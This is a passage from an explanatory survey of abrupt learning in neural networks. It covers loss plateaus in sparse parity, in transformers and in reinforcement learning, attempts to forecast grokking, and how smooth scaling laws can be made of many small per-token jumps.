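For the second position, label × x₂ = x₂ × x₄ × x₂ = x₄, since x₂² = 1. Inputs with a positive sum are more likely to have x₄ = +1, so the average over all 32 possible inputs is 6/32. For the irrelevant first position, the product is x₁ × x₂ × x₄ and the average is −2/32. Training therefore raises the weights on the two relevant positions and slightly lowers the others, although this neuron cannot compute the label alone.

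In larger tasks, the gap between relevant and irrelevant positions shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so random variation between batches can easily hide it. The weights also reinforce one another. In a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, much as in the three-number model of induction heads. Barak and colleagues proved that when k is at least 3, this network spends nearly all of its training time with an error rate of at least 49% as n grows.

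They also considered whether training was finding solutions by random search. Such a search is most likely to succeed at the very start, but none of a million training runs on small tasks finished much earlier than usual. The largest change in any weight since the start of training also grew steadily during the plateau. For two of the architectures, the error fell steadily from the beginning, so the plateau does not depend on the task alone.

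### What transformers do on a plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers, copy the first, and then write the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For the numbers 3, 5 and 16, the answer would be 3, 8 and 4. The network soon learned to copy the first number, but then its loss stalled. It tended to repeat the same token, and its internal representations of different positions pointed in nearly the same direction.

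Each output should depend on only one or two of the inputs. The share of attention on these inputs rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly changed. Gopalani and Hu shortened the plateau by multiplying the attention on the correct inputs by 10, and lengthened it by multiplying that attention by 0.5 or 0.2. When they supplied the embeddings and attention weights of a trained network and trained only the rest, the plateau disappeared. Supplying the trained MLP layer instead did not help. This is good evidence that slow learning of attention causes the delay.

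In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, representations also became nearly parallel within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, their average similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. So larger models pass through a similar state, but this doesn't show that they then acquire a skill suddenly. The closest match in a standard architecture is in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024), where a BERT model's loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly as it learned to fill in missing entries of a matrix.

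These plateaus occur over training time. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found similar ones as scale increased. They trained transformers on ten tasks, such as binary addition and searching a graph, and recorded the lowest validation loss reached with each amount of compute. On six tasks, the loss improved little over a wide range of compute and then fell rapidly. This is a direct counterexample to the metric-artefact argument's assumption that task loss falls smoothly, though only for networks trained on a single task.

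Naidu and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's activations. In the addition task, the probes could detect some of the carried digits before the loss dropped. Removing this information from a network that had learned to add 16-digit binary numbers raised its loss from less than a billionth to 0.03. That network therefore depends on the carried digits, but a network still on the plateau may not use them yet. Some features became harder to detect again after the drop.

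### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to solve puzzles in a programming language they invented. Before training, it solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. They first rewarded it for the share of test cases each program passed, and then only for programs that passed every test case. After this switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

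The score in that curve is all-or-nothing, since a program counts only if it passes every test case. When the reward was a finer score, the share of test cases passed, that share rose early and levelled off after about 100 steps, while fewer than 0.01% of programs were fully correct. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold improvement, but it is almost invisible on a plot from 0 to 100%. So the flat part of the curve doesn't show that the model had stopped improving.

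Here, however, the all-or-nothing score affects learning, because it is also the reward. Each training step used 768 answers. At a success rate of 0.01%, the model would produce a correct program about once every 13 steps, and at 1%, nearly eight per step. More frequent successes therefore give the model more to learn from. In the simplest mathematical version, a model with one adjustable parameter succeeds with probability p, which grows at the rate [p(1 − p)]². This probability takes about 900 units of time to rise from 0.1% to 1%, but only about 120 to rise from 1% to 90%.

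Adding easier problems to the training set can remove the plateau, so that a skill appears gradually instead of suddenly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen et al., 2026) analyses a simplified transformer trained on multi-step problems with a reward only for the final answer. If the problems gradually increase in length, success on shorter ones makes slightly longer ones learnable, and the reward rises steadily. If there are large gaps between the lengths, the reward stalls and then jumps. Experiments on multiplication with different mixtures of short and long numbers showed the same pattern.

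### Whether a gradual measure makes the jump an illusion

These results can be read as extending the metric-artefact argument to the loss itself. Just as accuracy can jump while the loss falls smoothly, the loss can drop suddenly while a circuit forms gradually. Nanda and colleagues favour this view and describe grokking as a process in which one mechanism gradually strengthens and another is then removed.

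Some quantity always changes gradually before a jump. The number of training steps, for example, rises smoothly but doesn't help explain why the jump happens. A useful progress measure has to be linked to the cause of the jump, and interventions like those of Gopalani and Hu are the best way to show that link.

Researchers also usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out. Nanda and colleagues had to know which five frequencies the finished network used before they could calculate the restricted loss. One of Mallinar and colleagues' two measures compares the features with those of a fully trained model. The largest weight change in the parity experiments is an exception, because it can be calculated without knowing the hidden positions or having a finished network.

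In sparse parity and the sums of neighbouring numbers, the quantity that stays flat and then falls is the loss that training reduces, so the sudden drop cannot be attributed to an observer's choice of an unreasonably harsh score. This argument is weaker for grokking, where the training loss falls early and only the test loss falls late.

### What such measures can predict

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when grokking will happen. A falling restricted loss shows that the network is getting closer to the trigonometric solution, but not how low that loss must be before the test loss drops. Understanding the mechanism can still lead to other predictions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one theory holds that weight decay favours whichever circuit produces its answers more efficiently. This theory correctly predicted that a network which has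 grokked can lose the ability again if training continues on too little data. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) calculates the approximate length of the plateau in a mathematically simple model.

Other signals appear before grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that a measure of the loss's curvature around the network's training path rises 600 to 1,600 steps beforehand. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports a threshold in the network's internal representations that is nearly the same for every random seed. But a reliable warning signal must also be absent in runs that never learn the task.

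Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested methods for predicting the jump on 466 grokking runs. On the arithmetic tasks, no method kept the false alarm rate below 5%, because runs that could not succeed showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their jump. One measure of the network's representations seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning on images, but it raised false alarms when Howe tested it on new runs.

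Forecasts worked better for induction heads, where the previous-token head is a known precursor. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. The precursor appeared about 975 steps before the ability to continue repeated text, or 15% of the time needed to acquire it. It also predicted almost perfectly which runs would acquire the ability first. A threshold in the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. All 30 runs acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the middle of that range would have been off by at most about 900 steps. Forecasts based on the precursor gave a range of only 300 steps, which included the correct step in all 15 held-out runs.

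Howe also designed an artificial language in which previous-token heads were useful for another purpose, and trained ten networks that could not learn to continue repeated text. The precursor raised a false alarm in all ten. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required early signs of the ability in the network's behaviour. To use this method on a large language model, developers would have to know the precursor of the ability they are worried about. They would also need comparison runs in which the ability can't develop, but they normally train a model of that size only once.

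## How a smooth average loss can hide abrupt changes

Scaling laws describe the loss averaged over all tokens, so they can hold even when performance on particular tokens or tasks jumps. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a smooth scaling law could consist entirely of small jumps.

### A power law made of steps

Michaud and colleagues start from three assumptions. First, predicting text takes many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and a network has either learned each one or it hasn't. Second, networks learn the most useful quanta first. Third, the usefulness of quanta follows a power law, so a few help constantly and most help very rarely.

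In the simplest version, each token depends on exactly one unit. The share of tokens that depend on unit k is

p(k) = k^(−(a+1)) / Z,

where a is positive and Z makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose a token's loss is B until the network learns the unit and A afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n units, its average loss is

L(n) = A + (B − A) · [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …].

For large n, the sum in brackets is close to the integral of k^(−(a+1))/Z from n to infinity, which is n^(−a)/(aZ). Therefore

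L(n) − A ≈ (B − A)/(aZ) · n^(−a).

The table shows an example with a = 1, B = 2 and A = 0.

| Units learned | Share of tokens that depend on the newest unit | Fall in average loss from the newest unit | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 0.076 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.95% | 0.019 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.24% | 0.005 | 0.07 |

Each new unit cuts the loss from 2 to 0 on the tokens that depend on it. But the 16th unit lowers the average by only 0.005, which would be hard to notice on a plot. Each successive doubling of the number of units comes closer to halving the average loss, as the formula predicts for a = 1.

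To get a law for model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every unit uses the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for N/C units, and L − A falls as N^(−a).

For data, they assume that a network needs at least m examples to learn a unit. With D training examples, the last unit n it can learn satisfies D·p(n) = m. Since p(n) is proportional to n^(−(a+1)), n grows as (D/m)^(1/(a+1)), and L − A falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). If m is 100 in the example above, the network needs about 42,000 training examples to learn the 16th unit and about 168,000 to learn the 32nd. Doubling the number of units therefore takes twice the parameters but four times the data.

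The theory thus predicts a relation between the two exponents, but the exponents in published studies vary too much to confirm or refute it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text. Repetition adds no new rare skills, so the number of units a model can learn depends on both its size and the amount of unique text.

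The theory also suggests why some tasks improve suddenly and others gradually. If a task depends on units 100 and 110, a model needs only 10% more parameters to learn both than to learn just the first. If it depends on units 100 and 10,000, a model needs 100 times as many parameters for the second improvement as for the first.

### Five hundred parity tasks at once

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data they built to satisfy its assumptions. They combined 500 sparse parity tasks, each depending on three bits from a shared set of 100. Extra input bits indicate which task to solve. With a = 0.4, the most common task appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

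In experiments on networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, the loss on each task stayed on a plateau and then dropped, mostly earlier for the more common tasks. The average loss over all the tasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law in model size, data and training steps.

The exponents matched less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29 and the measured value was about 0.45. One reason is that the time needed to learn a task grew more slowly with its rarity than the theory assumes, in proportion to p^(−0.81) instead of p^(−1). That alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. The limited number of tasks probably contributes too, since the derivation assumes an endless supply of rarer tasks and here there were only 500.

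This experiment shows that many sudden drops can produce a smooth power law in a real network, but it can't show that language has the same structure, because the researchers chose the separate tasks and their frequencies.

### Single tokens in the Pythia models

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia language models on about 10 million tokens. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from internal representations. Except for the largest model, their average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so a model ten times as large had a loss about 17% lower.

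The loss on some tokens dropped sharply between one model size and the next, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues describe this difference with terms from genetics. A monogenic token depends on one unit, as some inherited diseases depend on one gene, while a polygenic token depends on many units.

Suppose a model is predicting the last word of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", with made-up probabilities. A model that has learned nothing might give "Warsaw" a probability of 1 in 50,000, for a loss of 10.8. Learning that a place name is likely here might raise the probability to 1 in 1,000 and lower the loss to 6.9. Learning that Curie was Polish might lower the loss to 2.3, and learning her birthplace might lower it to 0.1. Each drop could be abrupt, but if the drops come at different model sizes, a plot with seven points would show a fairly steady decline.

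Polygenic tokens make the theory more realistic but harder to test, because one can explain any gradual curve by assuming enough small units. The Pythia losses don't fit the simplest version, in which every token's loss takes one of two values and the losses should form two clusters. Most of the losses are close to zero, and the average depends mainly on a spread of tokens with much higher losses. Michaud and colleagues concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

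### When each token is learned

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed single tokens through the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. They fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve,

loss(t) ≈ final loss + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − t₀))],

where σ rises from 0 to 1. The loss changes by Δ around time t₀, and a larger λ makes the change more abrupt. The learning times t₀ approximately followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later on.

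The researchers then gave every token the same average curve, shifted to its own learning time, and still reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell. The method also worked across 50 runs with different amounts of data and 60 runs with models of about 400 million to 6 billion parameters. So the shape of the overall curve depends mostly on when the model learns each token, and little on how the drops differ.

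The result is weaker evidence about how abrupt the drops are. An S-shaped curve with a small λ also fits a slow decline, and the fit still yields a learning time. The fit also assumes one main drop per token, whereas Michaud and colleagues saw improvement at several model sizes for most tokens. But the learning times do seem informative. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to passages with many tokens that a model was about to learn, its validation loss fell 11% faster.

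### Splitting the loss by direction

Even a single token's loss curve can hide a sudden change if predicting that token depends on several skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore splits the loss by token and then by direction of movement in the network's weights, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to all the weights. Its method, POLCA, chooses directions in which the loss has the highest curvature at various points in training.

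Over a short stretch of training, the change in a token's loss that comes from movement along direction b is approximately

(b · gradient of the token's loss) × (b · change in the weights),

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor measures how strongly movement along b affects this token, and the second how far the weights moved that way. Adding up these changes over training gives the token a separate curve for each direction. A clustering program then groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

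Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require a carried 1. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, but in the cluster with the most carries, only 51% of the digits needed one. This is hardly better than chance, since 45–50% of the tens and hundreds digits in random sums receive a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best cluster needed a carry.

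They also counted hidden breakthroughs, defined as those that start after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off. They found them in 35.5% of the POLCA clusters and in none of the clusters based on ordinary loss. With random directions, the best cluster was still 90% carries, but only 3% of clusters had a hidden breakthrough. The choice of directions therefore has little effect on finding the carries but a large one on finding late breakthroughs.

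The count of hidden breakthroughs can include clusters without any sharp change, because Kangaslahti and colleagues date breakthroughs with the formula that Chen and colleagues used for BERT, which gives a date even for a smooth curve. Most of the directions also come from after step 1,000, which may favour late changes.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 retained directions had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Some curves for single directions changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

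Calling these changes sudden gains in ability overstates them. Suppose movement along one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.5 while movement along another raises it by 0.4. The loss falls by only 0.1, and no test of the model's answers would show a jump. POLCA can reveal the abrupt parts of a smooth improvement, which is useful for studying how networks learn, but those parts may never appear separately in the model's behavior.

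### Simultaneous breaks in generated text

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a hidden change in the text a model writes. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

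Several statistics changed around epochs 230 to 250 of 600. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, and the average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The researchers also counted the correct words in each group of 21 words and divided the variance of these counts by their mean to get the index of dispersion. This index briefly returned towards 1 and then settled below it. A fourth statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from a random (Poisson) pattern, changed abruptly at the same time.

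Hong and Hong say that the training and validation losses are smooth and don't show the transition, but they don't plot either loss, so readers can't check for a small bend at epoch 240.

They present the statistics as continuous measures that avoid the metric-artefact problem, but the statistics change smoothly only with changes in the generated text. The model generally wrote the most likely character each time. If the probability of "u" after "yo" rises from 0.49 to 0.51, and the only alternative is a space, the output switches from "yo" to "you" wherever that happens. A tiny change in probability can therefore change many words at once, just as it can change a multiple-choice score.

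The statistics aren't independent evidence either, since they all describe the same text. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The index of dispersion is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.05 to 0.9, the first index falls from 0.95 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.05 to 0.9. Hong and Hong describe this kind of reversal as the signature of a phase transition, but it would happen even if the share of correct words rose slowly. A temporary fall in that share would be enough to cause the brief return towards 1. A better test would be to plot the probabilities the model gives to the correct characters over the same epochs.

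### Other routes to a smooth curve

The power law in average loss is weak evidence for discrete units, meaning skills that a network either has or lacks, because theories without such units predict it too. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several. In one, training data lie on a surface with relatively few dimensions, and larger networks approximate the correct answers across that surface in finer detail. In another, the task breaks down into mathematical patterns of decreasing strength.

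Some theories also divide what a network learns into units, but don't have it learn each unit abruptly. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks instead of assuming one, and its model includes the theory of Michaud and colleagues as a limiting case. But the paper suggests that networks learn many units gradually and in parallel, not one after another.

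Michaud and colleagues tried to measure the distribution of units directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted almost perfectly and grouped those whose losses had similar gradients. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. If each group is a unit, the theory predicts that group size falls with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. The same method gave −1.1 on the parity tasks, where the true exponent was −1.4, so the agreement for language is encouraging at best.

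*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that groups found this way often don't match any skill a person would recognise, and that the theory usually treats units as independent. Induction heads are a clear counterexample to independence, since they depend on a previous-token head. Michaud and colleagues hope to forecast new abilities from how frequently skills appear in the training text, but if a rare skill can only be learned after another, its frequency isn't enough to predict when a model will learn it.

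Chance could also produce some of the abrupt Pythia curves. Suppose that seven models each have an even chance of predicting some token well, whatever their size. There are 128 possible patterns of success and failure, and in six of them all the smaller models fail and all the larger ones succeed. About 5% of such tokens would therefore show a perfect jump even though model size had no effect. Even if only one token in 1,000 were this unpredictable, a search through 10 million tokens would find nearly 500 false jumps.

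Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that noise could explain the sharp curves and that several runs per model size would help rule this out. Wang and colleagues partly checked this for jumps during training, finding that the loss on their example tokens dropped at similar points in three runs with different seeds. But across ten seeds of the smaller Pythia models, the step at which a model learned to complete a repeated string varied widely. A test for jumps across model sizes could average each token's loss over many seeds and check whether the drop stays sharp. It should also use different runs to select the abrupt tokens and to measure them, so that the same noise doesn't affect both.
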